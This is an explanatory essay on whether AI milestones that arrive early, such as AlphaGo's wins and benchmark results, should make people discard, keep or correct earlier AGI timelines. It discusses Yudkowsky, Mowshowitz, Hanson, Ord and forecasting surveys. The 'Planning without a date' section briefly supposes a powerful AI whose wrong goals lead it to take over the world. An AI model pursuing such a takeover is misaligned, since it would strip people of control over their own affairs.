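# Whether surprisingly fast AI progress should make us discard earlier AGI timelines

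## What the question is, and the Go result that raised it

People who study AI have long tried to forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, and a forecast of its arrival is called an AGI timeline. Nobody can check a timeline until AGI exists, so people arguing over which timelines to trust tend to focus on lesser achievements that come sooner. When one of those comes years earlier than expected, people disagree about what to do with existing AGI timelines. A well-known case is AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London.

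In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. Chess programs had become superhuman by searching through possible continuations and scoring the positions at the end of each. That method failed in Go, where a player can have more than 250 possible moves each turn, compared with roughly 40 in chess, and where nobody could write down what makes a position good. In *Go-bot, go*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) rated the best programs of the day as strong amateurs on the full board. AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search method that other Go programs already used. One network proposed plausible moves and the other estimated who was winning, which let the search focus on the most promising continuations. In *AlphaGo*, DeepMind's announcement, Hassabis (2016) explained that the company trained the system on 30 million moves from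 expert games and then had it play against itself.

In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to nil in a private match. No program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap before. DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016, and in March AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in Seoul. It won four games to one, as Science News' *Year in review* (2016) recorded.

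The claim that AlphaGo's success came a decade early dates from its announcement. Silver (2016) and his DeepMind colleagues wrote in *Nature* that AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui was a feat "previously believed to be at least a decade away". Ten years later Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, made much the same claim about the win over Lee. Many people were surprised at the time. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, told Conn (2016), in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, that researchers had been waiting for computers to master Go but had not expected it so soon. David Fotland, who had written his own Go program, called the leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented" in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*.

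### Who had expected what

Silver and his colleagues cited three works for the "decade away" remark, from 2000, 2002 and 2014. The two older ones give it little support, because anyone who predicted in 2000 or 2002 that the win was at least ten years off was right. The third is a *Wired* article in which Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, guessed "maybe ten years" and added that he did not like to make predictions.

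David Levy's Go forecast is better evidence of surprise than that. Levy had spent most of his adult life working on game-playing programs and had an excellent record of predicting computer chess. In 1968 he bet £500 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and won. He later predicted that a program would first win a match against a reigning world champion in 1997, the year IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. For Go, he had been saying that champion-level play would take until about 2035. In HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, a month before the Seoul match, he admitted that he was wrong.

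In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, which the Future of Life Institute published on the eve of the match, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage asked how many other experts shared Levy and Coulom's surprise. He knew of no rigorous attempt to find out what experts expected of computer Go. He thought the claim that AlphaGo had come a decade early rested on cherry-picked opinions, and he gave three counterexamples. Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved one form of poker, had told him in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in the strength of Go programs from 2011 and predicted that they would overtake humans in 2015. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, had written in 2007 that a champion-level machine was possible within ten years. Wei's *Notch one more for computers* quotes a much longer forecast from a 1997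 *New York Times* article, which said computers might need a hundred years or more to win at Go.

| Forecaster | When | Event | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 1997 | a computer beats humans at Go | perhaps 2097 or later |
| Hsu | 2007 | world-champion level | by 2017 |
| Yamashita | 2011 | superhuman play | 2015 |
| Coulom | 2014 | a win without a handicap | about 2024 |
| Bowling | 2015 | superhuman play | by 2020 |
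| Levy | repeatedly, up to 2016 | world-champion level | about 2035 |

AlphaGo's success came some two decades earlier than Levy predicted, eight years earlier than Coulom predicted, within the limit that Bowling set, and a year later than Yamashita predicted. Hsu got the date right but wrongly expected brute-force search to be the method. This list is no more systematic than the one Brundage complained about. Bowling's estimate comes from a private conversation that Brundage reported after the Fan Hui result, and Brundage had himself been saying in public that Coulom was too pessimistic. The list is enough to show that experts had no single expectation for AlphaGo to beat, but it doesn't establish what the typical expert thought, and it is too late to survey them.

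Yamashita's projection succeeded, but progress slowed after he made it. Schaeffer and colleagues noted the slowdown in July 2014 and would say only that programs would "eventually" match the grand masters. Brundage conceded that anyone who had redone the calculation around the start of 2015 would probably have got a later date. Then progress sped up. Facebook's researchers added the search method used by other programs to a neural network that had played Go without any search, and their program rose two or three amateur ranks in a few months. Late in 2015, before DeepMind had announced anything, MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook's AI Researchers Built a Game-Changing Go Engine* raised the possibility that humans would soon lose their lead. Someone who followed the field week by week therefore had less reason to be shocked in January than someone who had last looked in 2014.

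Hardware accounts for some of the remaining gap. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, the chips that run neural networks most efficiently. Crazy Stone used a few dozen ordinary processors and no graphics processors. DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on machines of many sizes, and Brundage pointed out that hardware alone raised its Elo rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, the difference between an amateur and a professional. On the Elo scale, a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games. He estimated that on the smallest configuration, AlphaGo would have been only slightly stronger than the best existing programs. AlphaGo also had a larger team, with 15 to 20 people compared with one or two on Facebook's program.

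AlphaGo's win depended on its method as well as on money. On a single machine with eight graphics processors, the program won 494 of 495 games against other programs. When Silver and his colleagues compared ways of judging a position, the version that combined the value network with simulated games won at least 95% of its games against versions without that combination. Brundage estimated that AlphaGo's win came perhaps a few years ahead of the reported trend, and that it might not have been ahead at all of a trend adjusted for the new hardware, data and staff. Levy's explanation of his mistaken forecast of 2035 fits this rather well. He wrote that he had failed to allow for Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, deciding to take up Go.

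The surprise of the Fan Hui result left forecasters with quite different expectations for the Lee match. Fotland had just called the result unprecedented, but he and Jonathan Schaeffer, a veteran of computer games research, both still expected Lee to win. Brundage extrapolated from DeepMind's figures on how playing strength grew with hardware to the longer thinking time of the Seoul match, and arrived at roughly Lee's level. Since DeepMind was also improving the program, he gave AlphaGo a very good chance. One successful projection proves little, and he warned that the returns to hardware might diminish at higher levels of play.

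### What an AGI timeline is

Most of the Go forecasts were single dates. A timeline is a probability distribution over the possible years of arrival, usually with some probability left for "never". Reports often give only the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, and so leave out how likely the forecaster thinks a much earlier or later arrival is. Suppose two forecasters both have a median of 2045 for AGI, but one gives a 20% chance that it arrives before 2032 and the other gives 2%. If AGI arrives in 2031, it will be fourteen years ahead of both medians, but only the second forecaster will have been badly wrong.

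In this report, a forecast therefore "missed" if it gave a low probability to what happened, not merely if the event came before the forecast's median date. It is hard to say whether Coulom missed by this standard, because he gave no probabilities. He disliked making predictions, and his "maybe ten years" could fit with a one-in-five chance of a win within two years or a one-in-fifty chance. Levy's 2035 looks more like a miss, though he gave no probabilities either.

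A forecast date also depends on how the milestone is defined. This mattered somewhat even in Go: *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the arrival of top-level play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked Ke Jie, rather than to 2016. The differences are larger for AGI. Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, has two long-standing questions about it. One is about "weakly general AI", a single system that can pass a typed Turing test, sort out ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics part of an American college entrance exam and learn an old Atari game. The other is about the "first general AI system", which must pass a longer Turing test with hostile judges, score highly on expert knowledge and programming questions, and direct a robot to assemble a model car. In the site's July 2026 list of questions, the combined forecast was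 August 2028 for the weaker system and October 2032 for the stronger one, a gap of just over four years. Different people may have answered the two questions, but each had close to two thousand forecasters, so the difference in definitions probably accounts for most of the gap. Comparing an old forecast with a new one can mislead for the same reason if the definition changed in between.

Timelines come from four main kinds of source:

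- Expert surveys ask AI researchers for the chance of AGI by certain years, or the year by which they would give it a certain chance, and combine the answers into one distribution.
- Forecasting crowds, such as the one on Metaculus, pool the estimates of many volunteers, who can revise them whenever news comes in.
- Input models estimate how much of some ingredient AGI would need, most often the computation for training it, and work out when developers will have that much.
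- Trend extrapolations fit a curve to measured performance and read off the year in which it crosses a chosen threshold.

Yamashita's projection for Go came from an explicit model, while Coulom's guess was the kind of answer a survey of experts would have collected, though nobody held one. Brundage argued from the wider literature on technology forecasting that explicit models generally beat intuitive judgement, even when the models are naive. If so, a result that surprises experts need not count equally against a timeline built from a model. It may still count against the model for another reason, such as developers spending more than its author had assumed.

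### What to do after a miss

A milestone is a checkable achievement short of AGI, such as beating a Go professional. Many recent milestones are scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Within days of DeepMind's announcement of the Go result, a reader on the forum LessWrong asked in the thread *[Link] AlphaGo* (2016), "What, if anything, does it signal about when we get smarter than human AI?"

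DeepMind's Hassabis stressed that AlphaGo had learned by general-purpose techniques, which he hoped to apply to problems such as climate modelling. Brundage accepted that the techniques were fairly general, but said they had so far produced only narrow systems, each good at one thing. He argued that this did not yet amount to a way of building a general system. Someone who agrees with Hassabis will see a Go victory as more progress toward AGI than someone who agrees with Brundage, even if both were equally surprised by it.

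A forecast gave a milestone a low probability of being reached by a certain date, and it was reached by then. The same forecaster or method had also produced a timeline for AGI. Should we discard that timeline, leave it almost unchanged, or correct it?

Discarding a timeline means giving it no further weight. People who favor this argue that the missed forecast shows the forecasters do not understand what drives progress in AI, so their dates for later milestones are no better founded than the one that failed. The usual starting point for this view is a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk. Others would leave the timeline almost unchanged. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued for this in reply to Yudkowsky, on the grounds that a surprise in one domain carries little information about the many other abilities that AGI requires. Still others would identify the assumption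 that failed, correct it, and recalculate the date. Levy had already found that his mistake was not accounting for a well-funded laboratory taking up Go. If he had also had a date for AGI, his next step would have been to check whether it rested on the same assumption.

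## The case for discarding the earlier forecasts

People who would throw out an AGI timeline after a missed milestone reason roughly like this:

1. The forecaster thought a milestone unlikely to come by a certain date, and it came by then.
2. The beliefs behind that mistake also produced the forecaster's date for AGI.
3. A method that fails where people can check it deserves no trust where they cannot.
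4. So the AGI date deserves no further weight.

If a forecaster gave a probability, we can check whether the forecast missed. It is harder to know whether the same beliefs produced the forecaster's AGI date. One person may expect AGI late because she expects slow progress on benchmarks. Another may expect fast progress on benchmarks but think it means little for AGI, so a surprisingly high score doesn't affect his reasons for expecting AGI late. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, as an example of someone who trusts benchmarks less. It analyzes a survey in which 421 people forecast AI results for 2025. Respondents who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected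 such machines later, so their accuracy over that year gives little reason to prefer one group's AGI dates.

The argument depends most on the rule about failed methods. A missed milestone reveals an error, which people would usually just correct. Only this rule makes the error a reason to ignore the AGI date altogether. Taken literally, the rule is too strong. If a good forecaster gives many events a 5% chance, about one in twenty of them should happen, so a single miss doesn't show that the method failed.

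Discarding a whole model because its forecast date looks wrong also discards any assumptions it got right. Bio Anchors, the researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI and when developers could afford it. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander judged that most of the assumptions its critics had challenged were correct, although its central date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible.

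A weaker rule is easier to defend. Predicting AI two years ahead should be easier than predicting it thirty years ahead, so someone who can't predict two years ahead has given us no reason to trust their thirty-year forecasts.

### Yudkowsky's panel question

Yudkowsky argued from something like this weaker rule in his 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He described a conference panel where most of the famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive accomplishment they were very confident could not be done in the next two years.

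After a silence, two panellists gave tentative answers. One feat was a robot putting away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other was a high score on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that a reader needs common sense to interpret. In "the jug didn't fit in the cupboard because it was too tall", for example, "it" means the jug. The best recent result was between 50% and 60%, and the panellist was confident that nobody would reach 80% or 90% within two years. A few months later a new method reached about 70%. When Yudkowsky wrote, the prediction had a year left and had not been proved wrong.

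None of the panelists' predictions had yet proved wrong. Yudkowsky's evidence was their hesitation to make two-year predictions. He argued that if they understood AI progress well enough to say what would be impossible in ten years, they should have had plenty of two-year predictions ready. He concluded that most confident talk about AGI being far away came from having no model of progress, rather than a wrong one.

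Yudkowsky thought the earlier forecasts came from how hard the work felt. AI researchers spend months getting a system to do anything impressive, and they see all the ways it is still stupid. When someone asks them about AGI, they report how long it would take to build with their present tools. But the tools improve quickly. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years back one would have to go before a single graduate student with current tools could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks at that time. The most common answer was five years.

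A breakthrough can also feel equally difficult whether it is fifty years away or two. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. If experts say "fifty years" in both cases, their forecast doesn't help us tell which case we are in.

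Yudkowsky also pointed to a survey of 352 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues (2017). The researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans within 44 years, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave even odds within 121 years. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the 77-year gap is hard to explain if respondents were reporting a settled view of AI progress. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts first published by 80,000 Hours in 2025, Benjamin Todd noted a similar gap in the survey's 2023 round. He allowed that respondents might have been picturing a world where people keep a few jobs, such as priest, that machines could do better.

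I think the survey is better evidence for Yudkowsky than the panel. He asked for the *least* impressive impossible feat, and answering requires knowing the order in which abilities will arrive. That turned out to be hard even for people who followed the field closely. In August 2022, *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do* put the question to LessWrong again, this time about OpenAI's next language model. *GPT-4 prediction* was tempted to answer "Morse code", which no earlier GPT model could manage, but hesitated because abilities had been appearing in an order that had little to do with how hard they seemed. GPT-3, for example, had become good at translation at a smaller scale than it needed for fairly simple arithmetic.

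You can be unsure about the order and still have reason to think that the whole set will take a long time. A life insurer doesn't know which customers will die this year, but it can estimate how many will. The panellists' silence shows that they couldn't say what was coming next, but they may still have had a reason to think AGI was far off, and it was fair to ask them for it. Yudkowsky's historical examples have a similar weakness, because he picked cases in which the breakthrough came soon after the pessimism. As he acknowledged, people had also said that flight was decades away when it really was.

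He took AlphaGo as a sign that general techniques would go further than he had expected, but he did not conclude that AGI was near. He said that nobody knew whether a Go victory came ten years before AGI, and he thought people could rarely predict the timing of such breakthroughs with confidence more than a year or two ahead.

### Setting aside the 2022 tournament

Later writers could point to forecasts that had missed. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its participants included superforecasters, who were selected for their accurate records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the superforecasters gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060. They gave only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. Forecasting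 closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

80,000 Hours puts little weight on these dates, and Todd gives four reasons. The superforecasters had made predictions about the growth of training computation that had already proved false. They lacked expertise in AI, and their success in predicting near-term political events might not carry over to a new technology decades ahead. They also answered before ChatGPT led many people to shorten their estimates.

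The false predictions about computation support the case for discarding the earlier forecasts, because the amount of computation available for training affects when AGI arrives. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, cost more than the superforecasters expected any training run to cost by 2024. Errors like this can shift an AGI forecast by decades. Replacing Cotra's figures for chip prices, spending and algorithms in Bio Anchors with the tournament's moves the median from about 2050 to about 2090.

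The objection about ChatGPT, by contrast, shows that the forecasts are old, and the natural response is to ask the same people again. They might have given much earlier dates a few months later using the same method. Todd still gave some weight to every group he reviewed, including the tournament forecasters, and concluded that expert opinion could neither establish nor rule out AGI before 2030.

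The post *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of…* objects that people who favour early AGI dates reject late forecasts selectively. This is a fair worry, because forecasts of early AGI have failed too. According to 80,000 Hours, AI researchers have been too pessimistic. In 2022 they did not expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. The same review also describes the leaders of AI companies as having been too optimistic. Disqualifying forecasters for past misses would therefore rule out both groups.

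### Three things "discard" can mean

Giving a forecast no further weight leaves open what to believe instead. The most modest option is to ignore the old number and rely on whatever other evidence you have. Another is to fall back on a very broad distribution, on the grounds that nobody has shown they can do better. The boldest is to adopt an earlier date. People move between these without always noticing, and an invented example shows how much they differ:

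| Forecast | Before 2035 | 2035–2060 | 2060–2100 | After 2100 or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old forecast | 2% | 48% | 45% | 5% |
| Very broad distribution | 20% | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Earlier date | 30% | 50% | 15% | 5% |

The old forecast and the broad one both have a median of 2060. The broad forecast assigns ten times as much probability to AGI before 2035 as the old one does, but also five times as much to AGI after 2100. Only the last forecast has a different median, around 2045.

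The four-step argument supports ignoring the old number. It also gives some support to the broad distribution, because someone who has lost faith in a precise forecast should be less sure of the date. It doesn't support an earlier date, because an untrustworthy method could be wrong in either direction. To support an earlier date, the argument also needs the premise that the misses were in the same direction and that the AGI forecast has the same bias.

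Eli Lifland, a forecaster near the top of several public leaderboards, reviewed his record in *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022*. He and the other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects). Lifland disagreed with a reader who commented that all the forecasts seemed to have been wrong in the same direction, so human-level AI would probably come sooner than expected as well.

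Lifland replied that these few data points did not justify a strong update. An earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus had found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters erred in the opposite direction, expecting more progress than occurred. He thought MATH and MMLU were more relevant than the average Metaculus question, but not by enough to strongly outweigh that result.

I think Lifland was right to be cautious, given the evidence available then. He traced both misses partly to underestimating how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn them to language models. Because the misses share a cause, they are closer to one observation than to two. Later forecasts also erred in both directions. Epoch AI found that the median respondent to the 2025 survey underestimated scores on a cybersecurity benchmark and AI companies' revenue, but overestimated scores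 on a well-known coding benchmark.

The reader had also suggested falling back on general rates of technological progress, since detailed views of AI had mostly turned out wrong. A rough dataset of how long technical grand challenges had taken gave a median of about 35 years, which would put human-level AI around 2057. Lifland had kept his own view but had already moved his median from about 2060 to about 2050, so the fallback gave a later date than his revision. The reader would then have shortened the 35 years because machine learning was progressing quickly, but that is evidence about AI in particular, which the fallback was supposed to avoid.

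Another argument for an earlier date is that we should trust forecasters who have been right recently. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, gives more weight to Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford because their predictions for 2025 were very accurate. This applies the rule about failed methods in reverse, by treating success on predictions we can check as a reason to trust those we can't. It depends on the same link between short-range forecasts and AGI dates, and the 2025 survey gives little sign that the link is strong. Levy's record is also a warning, because his forecasts were excellent on computer chess but later off by about two decades on Go.

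### "Nobody knows" is not a reason for calm

Some people conclude from a failed forecast that nobody can predict AGI, and so there is nothing to worry about yet. Alexander calls this the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He was mainly criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody could foresee AI's effects and that society should press ahead. But Alexander noted that people had made the same mistake about timelines for years. If you have no idea when something will happen, he wrote, "sometimes the answer turns out to be 'soon'".

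Someone might have ignored AGI because the old forecast in the table gave it only a 2% chance of arriving before 2035. Once that forecast loses its credibility, it would be a mistake for him to keep ignoring AGI on the grounds that nobody knows when it will come, because the 2% was his reason for ignoring it. Unless he has other evidence that AGI is far away, he should now think an early arrival more likely than before.

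*Even after GPT-4* calls all AGI forecasts unrigorous, including its own, and then puts the chance of AGI before 2033 at significantly less than 0.1%. Its reason for the low estimate is that AGI needs advances in fundamental science that get little funding or attention. That may be true, but odds of less than one in a thousand require great confidence in that reason, and it is hard to see what justifies such confidence if all AGI forecasts are unrigorous.

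Uncertainty doesn't mean AGI is imminent either. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) warns against believing whichever date you like just because the evidence can't rule it out. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't, because the experts also find that credible. Assuming that the eruption was certain would be the same kind of mistake.

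Ignorance also doesn't determine exactly how broad a forecast should be. Alexander's suggestion of giving a 50% probability to a statement you know nothing about doesn't work for a series of dates. "AGI before 2035" and "AGI before 2060" can both have a probability of 50% only if there is no chance of AGI arriving in between. You have to choose a starting point, such as the history of grand challenges, and someone else can reasonably choose another.

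The rule about failed methods can also mislead when early forecasts fail. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) describes a person who knows that something important will happen but not when. If the person is cautious and warns about it in advance, the first warnings are wrong. People learn to laugh at them, and then the event catches them unprepared. In a case like that, we would expect a sensibly careful person to be wrong several times. Ord expects something similar if 2027 passes without AGI, because so many people took the scenario *AI 2027* as a firm prediction when its authors meant it as an illustration.

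### Planning without a date

Ord argues that we can plan with a broad distribution, so discarding a timeline need not leave us with nothing to plan with. His own distribution is for when AI will be powerful enough to double the rate of scientific and technological progress and, if its goals were wrong, to take over the world. Its median is 2038, and its 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. He bases it mainly on the lasting disagreement among experts rather than on their wrong forecasts, but someone who had lost faith in precise forecasts could use it in the same way.

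Ord gives the example of a book that takes about five years to plan, publish and have an effect. He puts the chance of such AI arriving within that time at about one in five. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have if AI were certain not to arrive first, and writing it may still be the best thing the author could do. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he added that individuals needn't each prepare for every date, since some can work on what would matter if AGI came next year while others build institutions for a world in which it comes after 2040.

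A LessWrong commenter replying to *Broad Timelines* accepts Ord's wide distribution but says most people should still focus on short timelines. People who agree about the probabilities can still disagree about the plan if they think differently about how much work aimed at each period would help, and neither side needs a single date. Yudkowsky made a related point using the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example that if we knew aliens would land in thirty years, we would start preparing now.

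But someone who gives *every* forecast zero weight can't adopt Ord's answer. His one-in-five chance is still a forecast, and he supports the shape of his distribution with those of other forecasters, including Cotra and Erdil. He even suggests that it would be reasonable to mix the distributions that Cotra, Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gave in 2023. Someone who plans this way no longer trusts any one of the three to name the year, but still gives each of them some weight.

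## The case that a surprise in one domain says little about AGI

When a milestone comes early, the field may be moving faster than the forecaster thought, or the problem may have been easier. The difference matters for AGI timelines. Suppose she believed that Go needed 100 units of research progress and that the field makes 10 units a year, so she expected a win in ten years. The win comes in two years. Perhaps the field makes 50 units a year, or perhaps Go only needed 20. If she thinks AGI needs 500 units, her original estimate was fifty years. A faster field cuts that to ten, while an easier Go leaves it unchanged.

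Mowshowitz argued in his 2017 reply to Yudkowsky that, on many reasonable views of AI, a new result is better evidence of how hard that one problem is than of how fast the field is moving. His examples were Go and two-player no-limit poker. He thought both results showed that machines find it easier than expected to play games with clear rules and a compact game state but a huge number of possible continuations. He would still revise his estimate of overall progress, though perhaps not by much.

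Mowshowitz also defended the panellists whose hesitation Yudkowsky had taken as a sign that they had no model. Even someone with a perfect model of AI progress would have no reason to have already identified the least impressive feat that AI could not achieve. They would have to work out what "very confident" meant, decide what counts as impressive, and search through many candidates. Mowshowitz also joked that, with Hassabis in the audience, naming a task might get it done sooner.

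Mowshowitz denied that a long-range forecast has to rest on short-range ones. He had watched two well-informed people try at length to find the root of their disagreement about AGI timelines, and concrete short-term predictions never came up. One reader compared this to climate science, where researchers can project a trend over decades without knowing next month's weather.

Mowshowitz was defending a position that people could hold, though, and he doubted that many did. He agreed with Yudkowsky that most talk of distant AGI wasn't based on any model. People who wrongly predict that AGI is near look foolish, and those who predict it correctly get little credit, so "decades away" is the comfortable answer.

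### Reasons to expect distant AGI despite fast progress

Mowshowitz listed many views on which AGI could be decades away, and said that most of them predict little about the next two years beyond a loose upper limit. The last two columns below show what each view would lead us to expect.

| Why AGI is far off | What to expect before then | What an early milestone should change |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning is close to its limits | Few impressive new results | A lot, because the view made it unlikely |
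| Problems get exponentially harder | Quick successes now, slow ones later | Little, unless the problem was one of the hard ones |
| Problems get exponentially harder, but resources also grow exponentially | Progress that depends on the growth of investment | The date, if it changes expected investment |
| Developers pursue profit and high scores, and that path doesn't lead to AGI | Better products and higher scores | Little, however high the score |
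| Civilization collapses, stops the research or can no longer carry out such a project | Nothing in particular before that | Almost nothing |
| The distance is so great that even the fastest plausible progress leaves decades | Many successes over a long period | Little, unless progress exceeds the assumed maximum |
| AGI needs a different kind of thinking from machine learning | Machines master many tasks but never all of them | Which tasks count as within reach |

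Someone who expected few new results because machine learning was nearly exhausted can't use Mowshowitz's argument to keep her timeline, since AlphaGo is the kind of result she said was unlikely. The argument works much better for someone who thinks AGI needs a different kind of thinking, who can expect machines to master Go, poker and many other things. But she needs a separate reason to believe that this kind of thinking exists and that machine learning won't produce it. Mowshowitz showed that such views are coherent but didn't try to show that any of them was probable.

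### The precedent of chess

Chess is the best historical case of an impressive result that said little about AGI. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) describes how people had long treated chess skill as a strong sign of general intelligence. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1973 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. The mathematician Claude Shannon had been more careful in 1950. He thought a solution to chess would force people either to admit that machines could think or to narrow what they meant by "thinking".

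Chess programs used a search called minimax, which scores the positions at the end of the search and works backwards, assuming that each player will choose the move that is best for them. Nobody can search every continuation, but a fast enough computer can search deep enough to beat the best humans. A person who plays at that level needs judgement, memory and patience, which are also useful for other work, while a chess program can only play chess.

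Ensmenger adds that the race to win chess tournaments drew researchers away from methods that might have generalized better, and that it produced little theory. If so, a milestone can come early partly because people put their effort into a shortcut instead of work that would have brought AGI closer.

Soon after the Seoul match, the computer scientist Michael Nielsen asked in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?* whether AlphaGo was another Deep Blue. He noted that Deep Blue's technology had been useful for little besides chess. Yudkowsky had already written in January 2016 that AlphaGo, unlike Deep Blue, was a sign that little time remained before AGI. Human players learn Go largely by intuition, using a brain that learns many other things in much the same way, and he suspected that neural networks had begun to capture something basic about how the brain does this.

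A LessWrong commenter replied that this argument "proves too much", because someone could have made it when computers mastered chess. People then thought searching through large numbers of possibilities was the foundation of intelligence, and chess players use the same kind of brain as Go players. The commenter added that Go suits neural networks unusually well, and that people can do things no network of the time could do without a lot of task-specific engineering, such as learning from a single example.

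The reply works against the part of Yudkowsky's argument that relies on the human brain. Another commenter tried to defend that part by pointing out that the same kind of brain tissue handles vision and most other thinking, so progress from vision to Go suggested everything else was close. The first commenter answered that a laptop also uses the same circuits for spreadsheets and video games. We can know that hardware is general without knowing how hard the remaining programs are to find.

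But Yudkowsky had another reason to distinguish AlphaGo from Deep Blue. IBM's engineers had built Deep Blue specifically for chess, while DeepMind had trained networks of a type that already worked on images. So the chess precedent alone can't settle the question. We also need to know whether the method behind a success works elsewhere, which researchers can test.

The example of chess also can't show that milestones *in general* are weak evidence about AGI. Every achievement so far has come before AGI, including any that turn out to have been important steps towards it. In 1997 someone could reasonably have said that a computer's win at chess showed progress only in chess, but people will be able to make the same kind of objection to the last milestone before AGI.

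### Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human Go knowledge and reached superhuman strength after playing itself for three days. It also merged AlphaGo's two networks into one. Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side of an old argument with the economist Robin Hanson about whether a single AI system might quickly outgrow the rest of the world (*AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, 2017).

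Hanson replied that computer scientists have long been finding simple, general tools, many of them superhuman. A computer sorts a list far better than a person does. Linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, beats people at prediction in a wide range of fields. Neither has brought us close to AGI. Most useful software combines many simple tools in complicated ways, and the hard part is usually managing the complexity. AlphaGo Zero added one more tool, and he saw no reason to think it was the last one needed.

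He also measured progress by its average over tasks about as varied as those in the world economy, because AGI in his sense would have to cover such a range. That average progress had been slow, and he had estimated that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries. Because the average covers thousands of tasks, a sudden jump in one of them barely changes it.

A commenter objected that Hanson was treating AlphaGo Zero as almost no evidence. Earlier game programs had relied on complicated combinations of specialized parts, and one general method had now replaced many of those parts and improved the result. If complexity were the main obstacle, we would expect the opposite. Hanson answered that he was treating AlphaGo Zero as the difference between having some number of simple tools and having one more.

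The commenter is right that simplification has to start somewhere if it is going to spread through the economy, so seeing it in Go should raise the probability of that spread at least slightly. But Hanson also has a good reason for keeping the change small. Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and an unlimited supply of practice games, so it is one of the first places where a simple learning method would work, even if most of the economy needed something more complicated.

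In a later post, Hanson compared AlphaGo Zero to a big earthquake. One big earthquake shouldn't much change our estimate of how often earthquakes of each size occur. This is true if we already have a long record that includes a few big ones. The argument is less convincing for AI, where the record is short and people disagree about what counts as one event.

### Doing the task without the competence

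Hanson's point was about the number of tasks, while the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) asked what a machine's success at even one task tells us. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, she argued that people who see a machine do something amazing in a narrow area often assume that the whole field is that much closer to general AI. Journalists and companies had described Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and GPT-3 as steps towards it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the assumption behind such claims the "first-step fallacy". His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

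The mistake is natural because in people, these abilities usually occur together. A person who answers questions about a text has normally understood it, and could also summarize it, argue with it or notice that a page was missing. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report that summarizes one of Mitchell's talks, gives the example of a program that extracts information from texts. We say it is "reading", and then credit it with much of what a human reader can do.

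Benchmarks encourage the same mistake. Researchers name them after the skill they hope to measure, such as "reading comprehension" or "language understanding". By 2021 the best systems had passed the human scores on several of these, and headlines said computers were becoming better readers than people. Mitchell pointed out that the tests covered only narrow versions of the skills. Systems could also score well by learning shortcuts, which are statistical patterns in the questions that lead to the right answer without the skill being tested.

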